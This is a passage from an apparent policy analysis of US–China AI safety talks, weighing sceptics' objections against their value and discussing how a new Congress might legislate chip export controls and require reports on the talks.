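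The results are still useful as a list of subjects to try first. They also partly fit the Cold War record, because cooperation on dangers that threaten both countries attracts less opposition than cooperation on advanced technology. But an exchange on biosecurity controls for AI touches on weapons knowledge, which cooperation on public health in the 1980s mostly did not. Fixing open-source software, one of the former officials' two favourites, would need the best models for finding flaws, and Washington restricts foreign access to those models.

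### The case against talking

Sceptics have a stronger case than the survival of the November talks might suggest. They fear that China would learn more than it revealed, and the accusations of copying strengthen that fear. It has some precedent, since the Soviet Union supplied late and poor data after the 1962 space agreement. A rival may also gain from what it learns, even if the talks make its AI safer.

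Negotiators can limit this danger by choosing the subject carefully and asking for something specific in return, as NASA did in the 1970s. Intelligence agencies could review AI exchanges as they reviewed exchanges with the Soviet Union, but these reviews would be less reliable because a good testing method can help a developer in ways that are hard to predict.

Some American hawks also object to talks because they think China has little reason to give anything up and long negotiations delay changes it would dislike, Kimmel reports. A possible example came in November, when the US government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration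 Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that their investigation had begun in 2024.

If Trump was right, the wish for good relations delayed a security measure. But he was talking about the whole relationship, including trade, and there is no sign that AI safety talks caused the delay. The chip rules came out three days before a summit, so talks do not always prevent action. Talks may have more influence over smaller decisions that the public never hears about.

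Talks can also replace action, since each government may want a summit announcement or a reputation for responsibility without intending to do anything. Kimmel accepts much of this criticism, and agrees that Beijing has been slow to honour earlier commitments and may mean something different by the same words. But he argues that the two countries can leave chips to their economic talks, accept that they will never agree on censorship, and still discuss dangers that threaten both. Under the parallel approach Sheehan favours, the talks would not replace domestic rules.

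The replies answer the claim that all talks are harmful, but they do not show that any particular meeting is worthwhile. A reasonable test of a meeting would be whether a laboratory or regulator did something differently afterwards. The AI talks have led to few such changes so far, though the United States has also given up little by taking part.

### What a new Congress may change

The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and the new Congress takes office in January, shortly before the trade truce expires. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling strongly that they would push the administration to enforce or reinstate strict controls on advanced chips. One target could be the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, though Bessent says those companies have ordered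 few.

Chip controls already have support in both parties. ETV Bharat reported that the House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, tracking chips after export, and making allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match American restrictions. The president can veto these bills, and any that have not become law by January will lapse.

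If Congress wrote the chip controls into law, the AI safety talks could become separate from the dispute over chips in practice, as the American experts want. Xi can now hope that Trump will relax the controls as part of a wider deal. Under a strict law, Trump would have much less to offer, so there would be less reason to bargain over chips in a meeting about AI safety. But China might lose interest in the talks if it had joined mainly in the hope of easier access to chips. The domestic calendar may also push the leaders towards easier subjects. An analyst quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) says that a deal on agriculture would help Trump politically after the Republican losses in farming states.

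Congress can require reports on what AI talks with China achieve, even though it cannot conduct the talks itself. In the early 1980s it required the State Department to report on scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union, covering each side's spending, the hours worked, the risk of giving away military technology, and whether the two sides had gained equally. A similar report on AI talks could reassure sceptical members or give them evidence for ending the talks. Part of it would probably have to be secret, because Chinese experts would say less if they expected their remarks to be published.
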